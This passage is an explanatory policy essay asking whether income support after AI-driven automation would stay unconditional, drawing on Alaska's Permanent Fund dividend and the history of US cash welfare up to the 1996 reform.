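# Would Income Support After Widespread Automation Stay Unconditional?

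## What "unconditional" means and how a payment can stop being so

An unconditional payment is money that a government pays without requiring the recipient to work, look for work, train or behave in a given way. The best-known form is universal basic income (UBI), a regular cash payment to every individual, rich or poor. The idea is much older than artificial intelligence, but companies and governments now include it in their plans because AI might take over a large share of paid work. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, an essay of June 2026, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, argued that a large and permanent fall in the demand for labour would probably make long-term income support necessary, and he named UBI as one way to provide it. Two months earlier, his competitor OpenAI had proposed direct dividends to citizens, as The Next Web reported in *OpenAI calls for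 robot taxes, a public wealth fund* (2026). German Chancellor Friedrich Merz has acknowledged that basic income deserves serious consideration, according to Mureithi (2026) in *AI, the Future of Work*, a news item from the Basic Income Earth Network (BIEN). Even if a payment starts without conditions, later governments could add them, and by then many recipients may have no wage to fall back on. The best available evidence on whether it would stay unconditional is what governments have done with the cash payments they already run.

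### Five kinds of condition

Writers on income support disagree about what "unconditional" covers. BIEN's *About basic income* defines a basic income as a cash payment "without means-test or work requirement" and treats the absence of both as part of being unconditional. The Stanford Basic Income Lab's *What is Basic Income?* also applies the word to guaranteed income, which is regular cash paid only to selected residents, usually people with little money. The Stanford usage is more practical because a government can drop a work requirement and keep an income test, or the reverse. In this narrower sense, a payment is unconditional if it comes with no requirements on recipients' conduct, whether or not it depends on their income.

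Welfare researchers often sort conditions into three groups, a scheme that the *Welfare conditionality UK Summary* adapts from Clasen and Clegg (2007). Conditions of category limit support to groups such as unemployed or disabled people, conditions of circumstance include passing a means test, and conditions of conduct require particular behaviour. Limits on how people spend the money and the proof they must supply to receive it are two other kinds of condition that matter for a payment meant to reach everyone.

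A condition on activity ties the money to work, job search, training or community service. Governments usually enforce it with a sanction, which cuts or stops the payment when somebody breaks the rule. Plans designed for automation can include such a condition from the start. Anthropic's Economic Policy Framework (2026) suggests monthly payments when unemployment is around 10%, but new entrants to the labour market would qualify only after a period of documented job search.

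An income test reduces or removes a payment as a person's income or assets rise. A government can get a similar financial result with a clawback, paying everyone and then recovering the money from richer recipients through taxes.

Every payment is conditional on belonging to some group. BIEN's definition promises a payment to "all", but Torry (2024) points out in *Basic Income A Brief History of the Idea* that it does not say who "all" are. A legislature can therefore narrow a universal payment by lengthening the residence requirement, excluding non-citizens or people with a criminal record, or raising the qualifying age. Membership rules can also reintroduce a work condition. *Work-related conditionality and the access to social benefits of national citizens* extends Clasen and Clegg's scheme to migration and describes how British reforms restricted both rights of residence and access to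 benefits. If a migrant's right to stay depends on having a job, a payment to all legal residents carries a work condition for that migrant but not for citizens.

Conditions on spending apply when the state pays in vouchers or through a card that works only in certain shops. BIEN rules these out by requiring cash. Conditions on proof and paperwork apply when people have to prove that they meet all the other rules, and keep proving it.

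Suppose a town pays $200 a month to every adult who has lived there for a year, whether or not they work and whatever they buy. The payment falls by 50 cents for each dollar of monthly income above $1,000, and recipients must return a form every six months with evidence of address and income. This payment is unconditional in the narrower sense and passes the spending test. It fails the income test because a resident earning $1,200 a month gets $100 and one earning $1,400 gets nothing. Someone who arrived ten months ago does not meet the membership condition. A resident who has lived there for decades and has no income can still lose the payment if the form goes to an old address.

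The five kinds also depend on one another. If the town abolished its income test, it could stop asking for evidence of income, which would remove some of the paperwork. Moynihan, Herd and Harvey (2014), in *Administrative Burden*, make the same point about asset tests in American programmes, and note that the rise in claims after such a reform may come partly from the lighter paperwork. Adding a condition adds paperwork, and a work requirement in particular needs a system for reporting work.

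### How programmes shrink without a vote to cut them

The most visible ways to change a payment are to repeal it or to openly amend its terms, for example by adding a work requirement. Both need a formal decision, which leaves a date and a record of who voted for it. For a long time, scholars of the welfare state looked mainly for such changes and found surprisingly few. Paul Pierson's *Dismantling the Welfare State?* (1994) explained why British and American conservatives in the 1980s had cut less than they promised. Cuts impose concentrated losses that people notice, while the gains are small and spread over all taxpayers, and popular programmes create constituencies that defend them.

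The political scientist Jacob Hacker accepted most of this account but disputed its conclusion. In *Privatizing Risk without Privatizing the Welfare State* (2004), he argued that most American programmes had survived but protected people against a shrinking share of the risks they faced. Earnings had become less stable and families had changed, while the programmes' rules had not. He called this drift, meaning a change in what a policy does without any significant change in the policy itself. *Drift and conversion* (Hacker, Pierson and Thelen, 2015) gives the example of the American federal minimum wage, which loses value as prices rise unless Congress raises it.

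If prices in the invented town rise by 3% a year and the council never adjusts the $200 payment, after twenty years it buys what $111 bought at the start. The income test also drifts if its $1,000 threshold stays fixed. Take a resident who earns $900 a month and whose wage exactly keeps up with prices. That resident gets no richer, but after four years the wage passes the threshold and the payment starts to fall, and after fifteen years it is gone. The scheme becomes less generous and more selective without anyone voting for either change. Drift cannot add a work requirement, but it can make an existing one much harsher, because twenty hours of work a week is harder to find once employers need fewer people.

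Hacker's larger claim is that much drift is political, because opponents of a programme can block the updates that would keep it working. His example is a clause in a 1974 law on employee benefits that exempted health plans financed directly by employers from state regulation. Hardly anyone noticed the clause when the law passed. Companies then moved to such plans to escape state rules, and they and their allies could keep new regulation away simply by blocking changes to the clause.

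Blocking a bill is easiest in a legislature with many veto points, the stages at which one person or body can stop it. An ordinary US law needs the approval of the House, the Senate and, unless Congress overrides a veto, the president. Suppose opponents of a cash payment control only the Senate. They cannot repeal the payment, because the House and the president would refuse, but they can block every increase while inflation reduces the payment's real value. Galvin and Hacker (2020), in *The Political Effects of Policy Drift*, expect this kind of drift where parties are polarised, veto points are numerous and policies have weak provisions for automatic updating.

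Indexation, which automatically raises a payment with prices each year, shifts the need to pass a new bill from the payment's supporters to its opponents. But a payment that follows only prices keeps its purchasing power while falling behind average incomes whenever the economy grows. In the rapid growth that some AI developers expect, it would fall behind quickly.

Galvin and Hacker stress that drift needs no active blocking, because supporters may lack a majority or spend their effort on something else. Drift can also enlarge a programme, and they classify American welfare and disability insurance as cases of expansion. A fall in real value is therefore weak evidence of intent. Evidence that somebody blocked a proposed update is much stronger.

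### Conversion and layering

In conversion, the people in charge of a programme redirect it to new purposes while its legal framework stays in place. Hacker takes the term from the political scientist Kathleen Thelen. The clearest example in Hacker, Pierson and Thelen's chapter is an 1890 law against business monopolies, which companies persuaded federal courts to apply to trade unions. Conversion requires discretion, so it is difficult in a public pension, where a detailed formula fixes what each person gets, and easier in a programme that gives money to lower levels of government or private bodies under loose instructions. If the invented town received its money from the state as a grant "to support residents", a new council could spend part of it on compulsory training courses without any change in the law.

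In layering, lawmakers leave the old programme alone and put a new one beside it. Hacker's American example is the growth of tax subsidies for private retirement accounts alongside the public pension. Suppose the town adds a bonus of $150 a month for adults in training, and raises the bonus with prices but not the original $200. After twenty years of 3% inflation, a resident in training receives $261 a month in the original prices, and a resident who is not in training receives $111. The original payment still has no work condition, but most of the $261 now depends on being in training.

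Hacker sorts these changes by how hard it is to pass a law and how hard it is to redirect the programme from within.

| | Programme is hard to redirect from within | Programme is easy to redirect from within |
|---|---|---|
| **Laws are hard to pass** | Drift: existing programmes cover fewer of the new risks | Conversion: employers restructure subsidised workplace benefits |
| **Laws are easier to pass** | Layering: tax subsidies for private retirement accounts | Revision: the 1996 reform of American cash welfare |

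A programme belongs in the right-hand column if officials have wide discretion over it or if its recipients are too weak politically to defend it. A flat payment to every adult would leave officials little to decide and would have very many recipients. If Hacker is right, its main dangers would be drift and layering. A payment to poor people alone would have fewer defenders, so open revision would be more likely. But the grid shows only what is likely, and Hacker based it on American experience, where laws are unusually hard to pass. A parliamentary government with a secure majority, by contrast, can amend a payment in a single session.

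One kind of change can also make another easier. In *Layering and Drift* (2005), a review of Wolfgang Streeck and Thelen's collection *Beyond Continuity*, the political scientist Henry Farrell observed that a programme becomes harder to defend when it no longer fits the needs it was created for. Similarly, Hacker argues that a programme is easier to revise or eliminate outright once drift, conversion or layering has weakened its supporters. A long period without legislation is therefore poor evidence that a payment is safe.

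### Administrative burden

A government can also leave the amount and the eligibility rules alone and make the money harder to get. Moynihan, Herd and Harvey use the term "administrative burden" for the costs people bear in dealing with the state, which they divide into three kinds. Learning costs are the effort of finding out that a programme exists, whether one qualifies and how to apply. Compliance costs are the forms, documents, interviews and renewals. Psychological costs are the stigma of claiming, the loss of control over one's affairs and the stress of not knowing whether the money will come.

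Suppose 600 adults in the invented town qualify for the full $200. If 60 of them fail to return the form, the council saves $12,000 a month, a tenth of the cost, though all 60 still have a legal right to the payment. The share of eligible people who receive a benefit is called its take-up. Moynihan and colleagues report take-up near 100% for the main American pension programme and well below that for most means-tested ones. They attribute the gap mainly to the work of separating the eligible from the ineligible.

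They add that burdens often serve legitimate purposes, such as preventing fraud, and are not bad in themselves. These purposes also make burdens politically useful, because a politician who wants a smaller programme can defend a longer form as a safeguard. Most people see the length of a form as a dull technical matter, so officials can change it with little debate.

Their evidence that burdens reflect deliberate choice comes from Medicaid, the public health insurance for poor and disabled Americans, under three governors of Wisconsin. Tommy Thompson and Jim Doyle shortened forms and made enrolment easier, mostly through quiet administrative changes, while Scott Walker planned a fee for some renewals. The evidence of intent is the match between each governor's stated aims and what happened to the burdens, which is suggestive but not proof. Thompson's record is also mixed. He vetoed his own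 legislature's proposal to remove the asset test, and dropped the test only when the federal government made that a condition of approving his plan.

Of the three costs, the evidence is strongest for compliance costs and thinner for psychological ones, which are hard to separate from the paperwork that produces them. In its account of Herd and Moynihan's later book, the Russell Sage Foundation notes that burdens often fall hardest on disadvantaged people, who have the fewest resources to overcome them. These are also the people who can least afford to miss a payment meant to replace lost wages.

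### Four questions for comparing programmes

Governments have paid cash on very different terms to residents of an oil state, poor mothers, working parents, pensioners and the unemployed. These programmes can be compared by asking four questions.

People may receive a payment because of their need, age, past work or claim to a share of common property, and the reason affects which conditions look reasonable later. A job-search rule, for example, fits an unemployment benefit more easily than it fits a share of oil revenue.

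Some payments are entitlements, which the state must pay to everyone who qualifies, whatever the year's budget. Others depend on an appropriation, a decision by the legislature to release money, usually for one year at a time. Opponents have to pass a law to cut an entitlement, but they may only have to wait for the next budget to cut a payment that depends on annual appropriations.

A payment can stop being unconditional by several routes, and most real changes combine more than one, as when a new scheme with conditions grows beside an old one that loses value. Asking who acted helps to identify the routes. Lawmakers may have rewritten the terms or added a scheme, officials may have redirected the money or the paperwork, or prices may have risen while nobody acted.

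If an amendment changed a payment's terms, the original terms lasted from the first payment until the new rule took effect. Drift has no such end date, and the nearest equivalent is to compare what the payment bought in its first year with what it bought later.

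## Alaska's Permanent Fund dividend, 1982 to 2026

Since 1982 Alaska has paid almost every resident, including children, a yearly dividend from an investment fund built with oil revenue. Recipients do not have to work or look for work, and the amount does not depend on their income. Several plans for an automated economy use the dividend as their model, and it has a much longer record than Iran's comparable payment, which began in 2010. In October 2026 each recipient got $1,200, less than a third of what the formula in state law would have produced.

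### What the constitution protects

By the mid-1970s the state had received about $900 million from Prudhoe Bay, its largest oil field, and Alaskans were asking where the money had gone. According to Persily (2026), in *Permanent Fund Has Been Permanent for 50 Years*, this concern greatly increased support for a savings fund. In 1976 a wide majority of voters approved an amendment to the state constitution creating one.

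The Alaska Supreme Court explained in *Wielechowski v. State of Alaska* (2017) that the amendment requires at least 25% of the state's royalties, lease rentals and similar mineral income to go into the Permanent Fund. The state may use the fund's principal only for investments that produce income, so legislators cannot spend it without another constitutional amendment. The fund needed its own clause because Alaska's constitution otherwise forbids dedicating revenue to a particular purpose. The constitution's framers feared that earmarking would take control of spending away from the legislature and the governor.

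The investment income has no such protection. The amendment sends it to the general fund, the state's main account for ordinary spending, "unless otherwise provided by law". According to the ballot summary, the legislature could appropriate this income, and neither the summary nor the amendment mentioned a dividend. Since the 1980s the income has gone into a separate account, the earnings reserve, which the legislature can draw on through its ordinary budget.

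The legislature cannot spend the principal, but the principal needs regular transfers from the earnings reserve to keep up with inflation, and those transfers also require an appropriation. Notes to the accounts of the Alaska Permanent Fund Corporation, the state body that manages the money, list five years between 2016 and 2022 in which the legislature made no such transfer, although it twice moved an extra $4 billion into the principal.

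### Who receives it

The legislature created the dividend in 1980. The original plan would have given each adult $50 for every year of residence since Alaska became a state in 1959, so a resident of 21 years would have received $1,050 and a recent arrival $50. Newcomers sued, and in *Zobel v. Williams* (1982) the US Supreme Court held that the plan violated the Fourteenth Amendment's guarantee of equal protection. The Court rejected the state's argument that it could reward people for their past contributions. The legislature then authorised equal payments to everyone who had lived in Alaska for six months. The first cheques went out in June 1982 for $1,000, which Persily describes as an arbitrary round number.

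Legislators later tightened the eligibility rules, and the courts loosened some of them. The Permanent Fund Dividend Division's *Historical Timeline* records that in 1989 the legislature raised the residence requirement to 24 months, excluded felons and required applicants to spend some time in the state. A year later, a court struck down the 24-month requirement and set the period at 12 months. Further laws excluded people with a misdemeanour conviction and certain earlier offences. Since September 2026, people whose convictions a court has overturned can ask the division to review the years they missed. Applicants required to register for the federal military draft must also have done so.

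The dividend does carry a few conditions on conduct, but they affect small groups and none concerns work. The larger practical condition is having to apply every year, between January and March, and report absences of more than 90 days. According to the division's *Annual Report 2019*, staff marked about 225,000 of 679,000 applications for review and denied some 23,000. Of the roughly 4,000 people whose informal appeals reached a decision, 65% won, which suggests that many denials resulted from missing evidence or mistakes. An appeal cost $25 unless the applicant qualified for a waiver.

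The number of dividends Alaska paid fell from 93% of its population in 2000 to 84% in 2024, according to the Alaska Department of Revenue's *Summary of Dividend Applications & Payments*. The population includes newcomers and others who do not qualify, so these percentages are not take-up rates. Applications also fell relative to population, and began falling before the dividend amount shrank.

### The formula

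From 1983 to 2015, the dividend amount followed a statutory formula. The Department of Revenue's calculation for 2014 is below, taken from a legislative packet on a proposed amendment, SJR 1.

1. Add up the fund's net income over the last five financial years. Net income here means interest, dividends and profits on assets the fund has sold, and leaves out gains on assets it still holds. The five figures were $1,590 million, $2,143 million, $1,568 million, $2,928 million and $3,531 million, for a total of $11,760 million.
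2. Take 21% of that total, which gives $2,469.6 million. A fifth of the total would be one average year's income, so this is slightly more than that.
3. Take half of the result, $1,234.8 million, and transfer it from the earnings reserve to a dividend fund.
4. Add $10.6 million left over from the previous year, then subtract $36.8 million for running costs, other designated expenses and late claims. That leaves $1,208.6 million.
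5. Divide by the expected number of recipients, about 641,500. Each person got $1,884.

The five-year total smooths the payment, because a market crash stays in the calculation for five years but never makes up the whole of it. The formula also adjusted the dividend automatically, as indexation would, but it followed the fund's profits instead of prices. The payment could fall without any decision by a politician, as it did from $2,069 in 2008 to $878 in 2012.

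The subtraction in step 4 has let the legislature spend a little dividend money on other things. In 2019 the legislature took $47.2 million, or about $75 per recipient. About $17.9 million went to a program that protects people who could otherwise lose means-tested benefits because the dividend counts as income. Another $17.8 million paid for health care in prisons.

### The 2016 veto

Oil prices collapsed in 2014 and 2015, sharply reducing the state's main source of revenue. In May 2016 the legislature appropriated an estimated $1,362 million for dividends, in line with the formula. In June Governor Bill Walker used his line-item veto to cut the sum to $695.65 million. The legislature needed a three-quarters vote to override him, but it met in July and did not hold one. Each recipient got $1,022. The formula would have paid $2,052, according to a column in the Alaska Watchman (2026).

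Bill Wielechowski, a sitting state senator, and two former legislators sued. They argued that the words "unless otherwise provided by law" had allowed the legislature to set up an automatic transfer to the dividend fund, which would need no yearly appropriation that the governor could veto. The trial judge thought it unlikely that the amendment's supporters would have made so drastic a change in such vague language. In August 2017 the Alaska Supreme Court also ruled against the plaintiffs, holding that the 1976 exception covered revenue going into the fund, not income coming out of it. Legislators could therefore write any dividend formula they liked, but the amount paid would still depend on each year's budget.

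The uncertainty was much older than the case. According to a 1980 attorney general's opinion, dividends could probably be paid automatically, but a court might require an appropriation. Legislatures had passed one every year since 1982, apparently to be safe. For more than three decades the dividend looked like an entitlement because nobody in power had tried to pay less than the formula amount.

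### A draw without a dividend rule

Walker's administration wanted to replace the formula. Hoffbeck set out its plan in *Modeling for the Permanent Fund Protection Act*. The plan would have paid a $1,000 dividend for two years and then a fixed share of royalties and of a yearly draw from the fund, which the administration expected to yield about the same amount. The 2018 law set the size of the draw but not of the dividend. The state may now draw 5% of the fund's average market value over five earlier years, down from 5.25% at first. The money goes to the general fund, whereas the old transfer went straight to the dividend fund.

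For the budget year that began in July 2023, the fund's average value was $70.5 billion and the draw was $3.526 billion. Under the old formula, which is still in the statutes, $2.248 billion of the draw, or 64%, would have gone to dividends. The legislature paid out $819 million, or 23%.

In the table, payments up to 2024 are the Department of Revenue's figures, and the Alaska Legislature (2025) separates out the energy relief for 2022 and 2024. The formula amounts after 2015 are estimates. Those for 2017 to 2023 come from applying the statute to the Permanent Fund Corporation's published income, with an allowance for programme costs. The 2024 estimate is from Keithley's *What would the amount of the PFD have been*, the 2025 estimate is from Fortune (2025), and the 2026 estimate is from Keithley's *PFD cuts leave money on the table* (2026).

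| Year | Paid per person | Of which energy relief | Formula amount | Share of formula paid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1982 | $1,000 (roughly $3,400 in 2026 prices) | – | no formula yet | – |
| 2015 | $2,072 | – | $2,072 | 100% |
| 2016 | $1,022 | – | $2,052 | 50% |
| 2017 | $1,100 | – | about $2,400 | 46% |
| 2018 | $1,600 | – | about $3,000 | 53% |
| 2019 | $1,606 | – | about $2,900 | 55% |
| 2020 | $992 | – | about $2,900 | 34% |
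| 2021 | $1,114 | – | about $3,900 | 29% |
| 2022 | $3,284 | $662 | about $4,200 | 78% |
| 2023 | $1,312 | – | about $3,500 | 37% |
| 2024 | $1,702 | $298 | about $3,600 | 47% |
| 2025 | $1,000 | – | about $3,800 | 26% |
| 2026 | $1,200 | $200 | about $3,900 | 31% |

The Wrangell Sentinel (2015) put the value of the 1982 payment at $2,469.60 in 2015 dollars. Consumer prices have risen by nearly 40% since 2015, which makes that payment worth roughly $3,400 today. The 2025 dividend was the lowest ever after inflation, as Sabbatini (2026) noted in *Payment of $1,200 PFDs begins Oct. 1*.

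From 2016 to 2026, an Alaskan who qualified every year received about $15,900 in dividends, compared with roughly $36,000 under the formula. This gap slightly overstates the loss, because larger dividends would have left less money invested and reduced the fund's later income, on which the formula depends.

Later shortfalls against the dividend formula are also harder to see than the 2016 cut was. When the 2017 payment came out, officials told Alaska Public Media (2017) that they had not worked out what the formula would have paid. Keithley, who campaigns for larger dividends, knows of no government office that regularly publishes the figure. Most Alaskans remember the year the dividend halved, but finding the $2,700 shortfall in 2026 takes several documents and some arithmetic.

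### Elections

The legislature now chooses the amount of the dividend, so it could choose a larger one when its members face voters. Brooks reports in *Alaska's 2025 Permanent Fund dividend will be $1,000* (2025) that lawmakers have approved bigger dividends in election years since 2020. Payments averaged $2,062 in the election years 2022, 2024 and 2026, and $1,142 in 2021, 2023 and 2025.

The pattern does not hold for 2020, an election year in which the state paid $992, less than in 2019 or 2021 and the lowest amount since 2013. The first cut below the formula amount also came in an election year, 2016. That leaves three pairs of years, and the $3,284 paid in 2022 accounts for most of the difference between them.

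The 2026 payment included $200 of energy relief, without which the dividend was $1,000, the same as in 2025. The state added such relief in 2008, 2022, 2024 and 2026. All four were election years, but oil prices were high in three of them, so the treasury had more to distribute. KSTK (2026) attributed the latest relief to higher oil revenue caused by the war between the United States and Iran. Elections may well affect how legislators divide a windfall, but the evidence is too weak to show that elections determine the size of the dividend.

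### Schools, services and the same pot of money

The state budget is a better guide to the size of the dividend. In May 2026 the chair of the Alaska Permanent Fund Corporation's trustees said that the Permanent Fund supplies 66% of the state's general fund (minutes, *Board of Trustees Regular Meeting*, 2026). Alaska has no state income tax and no statewide sales tax, so to pay a larger dividend it has to cut services or draw on savings, unless it creates a new tax or oil revenue is high.

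The 2025 dividend cost $685.3 million, more than any state department except education ($1.4 billion) and health ($1.1 billion). Governor Mike Dunleavy had proposed about $3,900 per person that year, which would have used up more than half of the state's main reserve (Stone, 2025). Legislators cut both the dividend and services instead. Dunleavy asked for a full dividend again for the following year. His plan, summarised in the Alaska Legislature's *UGF Short Fiscal Summary* (2026), put $2,366 million into dividends and $4,772 million into running state agencies, with a deficit of $1,540 million before transfers. The $1,681 million increase in dividend spending accounted for the entire deficit. Legislators settled on a $1,200 dividend and a one-time increase in school funding.

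Supporters of the full dividend reply that cutting it is in effect a tax that falls hardest on the poor. Keithley cites the economist Matthew Berman, who called it "the most regressive tax ever proposed". Since everyone loses the same sum, the 2026 shortfall of about $2,700 is 13.5% of an income of $20,000 and 1.35% of an income of $200,000. Whether poorer Alaskans lose overall also depends on how the state spends the money it keeps, because they rely more than others on public schools and health programmes.

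The evidence on jobs comes only from a model. The *SJR 1* packet reproduces estimates by the Alaskan economists Mouhcine Guettabi and Gunnar Knapp that cutting dividends by $1 billion would eliminate about 7,000 jobs in the state because households would spend less. They expected cuts to state government to have a larger effect because those remove public jobs directly.

### What the dividend did to work

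One objection to paying people without a work condition is that they will work less. Damon Jones and Ioana Marinescu tested this on Alaska in *The Labor Market Impacts of Universal and Permanent Cash Transfers* (2022). Since nearly everyone in the state gets the dividend, they could not compare recipients with similar Alaskans who went without. Instead, they estimated what would have happened without a dividend by using a synthetic control, a weighted mix of other American states that resembled Alaska as closely as possible before 1982. Their employment figures ran to 2014 and came from the Current Population Survey, a large monthly survey of American households. They repeated the exercise for other states, as if those had introduced a dividend, to see how large a gap between a state and its synthetic control could arise by chance.

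Jones and Marinescu found no effect of the dividend on the share of people in work. The share working part-time was 1.8 percentage points, or 17%, higher than in a synthetic Alaska built from data on other states. They suggest that two effects offset each other: some people probably work less when they receive money, but recipients also spend the dividend locally, which raises the demand for workers. Employment responded more favourably in trades that serve local customers than in industries that sell outside the state, which supports this explanation.

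The result is credible for a payment of this size, although the data cover only a few years before 1982 and no mixture of other states closely resembles a small economy during an oil boom. The dividend's small size is a more important limitation. The $1,305 paid in 2009 added 3% to average income, according to work by the economist Scott Goldsmith in the *SJR 1* packet. Nobody can live on that, so the study cannot show what people would do with a payment large enough to replace a wage.

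### Why the amount changed and the terms did not

In 44 years of payments, no Alaskan law has made the dividend depend on work or income, even when the state was short of money. An income test could have saved money while keeping the full payment for poorer residents. The reason for the payment probably helps explain why legislators never passed one. Wielechowski argued for *SJR 1* on the ground that every Alaskan should receive a share of the state's resources, and if the dividend is a share of common property, legislators have little reason to ask whether the owner has a job. The legislature can also save money more easily by appropriating less and cutting the dividend for everyone.

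This way of cutting fits awkwardly into Hacker's scheme. One governor halved the dividend in a single month, though a flat payment with a fixed formula and some 640,000 recipients ought to have been hard to redirect, with drift as its main danger. The closest match is conversion, because the formula stayed in the statutes while the money went to other purposes. The recipients were numerous enough to defend the payment, but the constitution required no vote on the cut that they could have blocked. Inaction protects an entitlement but leaves a payment that needs a yearly appropriation at zero.

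In January 2015, before the veto, Wielechowski introduced *SJR 1*, which would have written the formula into the constitution as a minimum and made the transfer to the dividend compulsory. It never became part of the constitution. Legislators introduced 15 bills concerning the fund in 2026, and none passed.

One proposal from that session would cut the yearly draw from 5% to 4.5%. The corporation's advisers expect its investments to earn about 4.8% a year after inflation, slightly less than the state takes out, although past returns have often exceeded the forecast. At 4.5%, the state would have a tenth less to divide between dividends and other spending.

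## American cash welfare before and after the 1996 reform

Alaska's legislature cut the dividend without ever adding a work requirement, but Congress added one to cash aid for poor families with children. The federal government began helping states pay for this aid in 1935, partly so that mothers could stay out of paid work. By 1996 Congress had also ended the legal right to the aid and let states spend most of the money on other things. The number of families receiving cash fell from a peak of 5.1 million in March 1994 to fewer than 924,000 in December 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's history of the 1996 law, *PRWORA at 30* (2026).

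### Paying mothers to stay at home

The 1935 Social Security Act created Aid to Dependent Children, which Congress later renamed Aid to Families with Dependent Children (AFDC). The program paid part of the cost of state cash aid for children who had lost a parent's support through death, absence or incapacity. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Temporary Assistance for Needy Families (TANF) Block Grant* (2025), the drafters wanted to "release" these children's mothers "from the wage-earning role". Families had to be poor to qualify, but for 32 years federal law did not require mothers to work.

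States and counties added their own conditions. Elizabeth Lower-Basch (2026), in *Thirty Years of Temporary Assistance for Needy Families*, counts 23 states that adopted "suitable home" laws between the late 1940s and the early 1960s. These laws let officials refuse aid to mothers they judged unfit, and officials often judged Black and never-married mothers unfit automatically. Some states refused aid if a man was in the home. Others made able-bodied mothers and older children work in the fields during the farming season, although the federal programme existed to spare mothers from having to earn.

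Federal officials and judges removed many of these rules. In 1961 Arthur Flemming, the secretary of health, education and welfare, barred states from refusing aid because they considered a home unsuitable. In *King v. Smith* (1968) the Supreme Court struck down Alabama's rule against aid to mothers who lived with a man. The state had used it to deny aid to 16,000 children between 1964 and 1967, according to the Child Welfare League of America, which filed a brief in the case. A year later the Court rejected one-year residence requirements, partly on the equal-protection ground it later used to strike down Alaska's first dividend plan. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970) it held that AFDC was an entitlement for everyone who met the statute's terms, and that a state had to hold a hearing before stopping anyone's payments.

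The number of families on AFDC rose from under 1 million in 1960 to 3.1 million in 1973. The Congressional Research Service attributes most of the increase to higher take-up among eligible families, because states lost the power to turn some families away and lawyers helped others to claim. The moral tests and the difficulty of claiming had evidently kept spending well below what the formal rules would have produced. But the Supreme Court never recognised a constitutional right to a minimum income. The entitlement came from a statute, so Congress could end it with a new law.

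### Why work became the issue

From 1939 Social Security paid benefits to the widows of insured workers, and AFDC increasingly served mothers whose partners were alive but absent. Many Black widows still had to rely on AFDC because Social Security at first excluded farm work, the occupation of 41% of employed Black men in 1940.

The share of women with children under 18 who were in the labour force rose from 22% in 1950 to 70% in 1995. The original case for AFDC assumed that mothers did not normally earn wages. Once most of them did, voters found it easier to accept that mothers on welfare should work too. This weakened the case for AFDC regardless of how well the programme worked.

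In 1967 Congress passed the first federal work requirement for AFDC mothers and created the Work Incentive programme, which offered training and job services. Congress also let recipients keep part of their earnings. Until then they lost a dollar of benefit for each dollar earned, which gave them a reason to avoid work or hide their wages.

### Nixon's guaranteed income

In August 1969 President Richard Nixon proposed replacing AFDC with the Family Assistance Plan. The federal government would guarantee a minimum income to families with children, including those with a working parent, and reduce the payment gradually as earnings rose. In *Address to the Nation on Domestic Programs*, Nixon (1969) rejected the label "guaranteed income" because it implied "a right without any responsibilities". Recipients would have to accept work or training if suitable jobs were available, except for people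 unable to work and mothers of preschool children.

Nixon's welfare plan would have cost an extra $4 billion and made 13 million more people eligible for aid, according to the Nixon Foundation (2013). The House passed it by 88 votes in April 1970 (Remapping Debate, *Guaranteed income's moment in the sun*). That June the administration offered the Senate amendments that included a stricter work requirement (Nixon, 1970, *Statement Announcing Extensions of Welfare Reform Proposals*), but the Senate Finance Committee still rejected the plan.

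Time magazine reported that a second version would have guaranteed $2,400 a year to a family of four. It passed the House in 1971 and failed in the same committee. Southern conservatives opposed the plan, and liberals never united behind it. In 1972 the committee proposed guaranteeing jobs instead of income to parents of school-age children, and that proposal failed too. A similar plan from President Carter also failed later in the decade.

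Nixon's work condition did not win over the conservatives he needed, and one committee stopped the bill even though the House had passed it twice. The veto points that protect existing payments from repeal also prevented this one from being enacted.

### What the experiments found

While Congress debated, the government was testing the idea behind the plan, the negative income tax. Robert Moffitt (1981), in *The negative income tax*, summarised four experiments that ran in different parts of the country between 1968 and 1978, with samples of 800 to 4,800. Researchers randomly assigned low-income families either to receive payments or to serve as a control group. The payment followed a formula:

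B = G − tY

Here B is the benefit, G the guarantee for a family with no other income, Y the family's income and t the rate at which the benefit falls as income rises. On average, G was about the poverty line ($6,191 a year for a family of four in 1977) and t was 0.5. A family earning $4,000 would have received a benefit of $4,191, for a total income of $8,191. The benefit would have reached zero at an income of $12,382. None of the experiments had a work requirement.

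Recipients worked less than the control group. Husbands reduced their hours by about 1% to 8% and single mothers by 12% to 28%. Estimates for wives ranged from almost nothing to 55%, though Moffitt suspected that the highest figure was a statistical anomaly. Most husbands did not change how much they worked, and a small number spent time out of work, typically because they took longer to find their next job.

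These figures have several weaknesses. Most families knew that the payments would stop after three years, and those promised five years in Seattle and Denver reduced their work substantially more, so a permanent payment might have a larger effect. But single mothers receiving payments in Gary, Indiana, under-reported their earnings, and correcting for this cut the estimated fall in their hours from 28% to about 9%. A later reanalysis by W. Craig Riddell and his co-authors found that randomisation had failed to produce comparable groups in Gary and Seattle, but for New Jersey and Denver it estimated much larger responses than the consensus. The size of the effect is still disputed, especially for single mothers.

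Most results of the income maintenance experiments appeared too late to explain the defeat of Nixon's plan. But Moffitt wrote in 1981 that they had strengthened the case for work requirements and guaranteed jobs, which were then in favour. The Boston Fed's *Lessons from the Income Maintenance Experiments* records that a 1986 conference found no reliable support for early reports that the payments had also broken up marriages in Seattle and Denver.

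### Work programmes and waivers

In 1981 Congress adopted President Reagan's proposal to limit the earnings allowance, mostly to the first four months of a job. It also gave states more power to require unpaid work in exchange for benefits. Many employed mothers lost AFDC at once. Most of the mothers who remained were not working, which made it easier to describe welfare as a programme for people who did not work.

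The Family Support Act of 1988 required some recipients to join a programme of education, training and job services, and guaranteed child care while they took part. It was the first broad work or training obligation for single parents. States were asking the federal government for waivers of AFDC's rules before they had fully phased in the Act, and the Reagan, George H. W. Bush and Clinton administrations granted them. Some states used waivers to stop a whole family's benefit when a parent broke a rule, or to deny extra money for a child born while the mother was on welfare. Wisconsin got permission to end benefits after two years for recipients in two counties.

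States had therefore tried most of the 1996 law's conditions before Congress adopted them nationally. Caseloads rose again from 3.7 million families in 1988 to the 1994 peak, this time mainly because more families qualified. Bill Clinton had promised in 1992 to "end welfare as we know it", and Republicans won control of Congress in 1994. Clinton vetoed two of their bills before signing a third on 22 August 1996.

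### What the 1996 law changed

The 1996 law replaced AFDC with Temporary Assistance for Needy Families (TANF) and states that no individual is entitled to assistance. Federal law no longer requires a state to pay a family that meets every condition.

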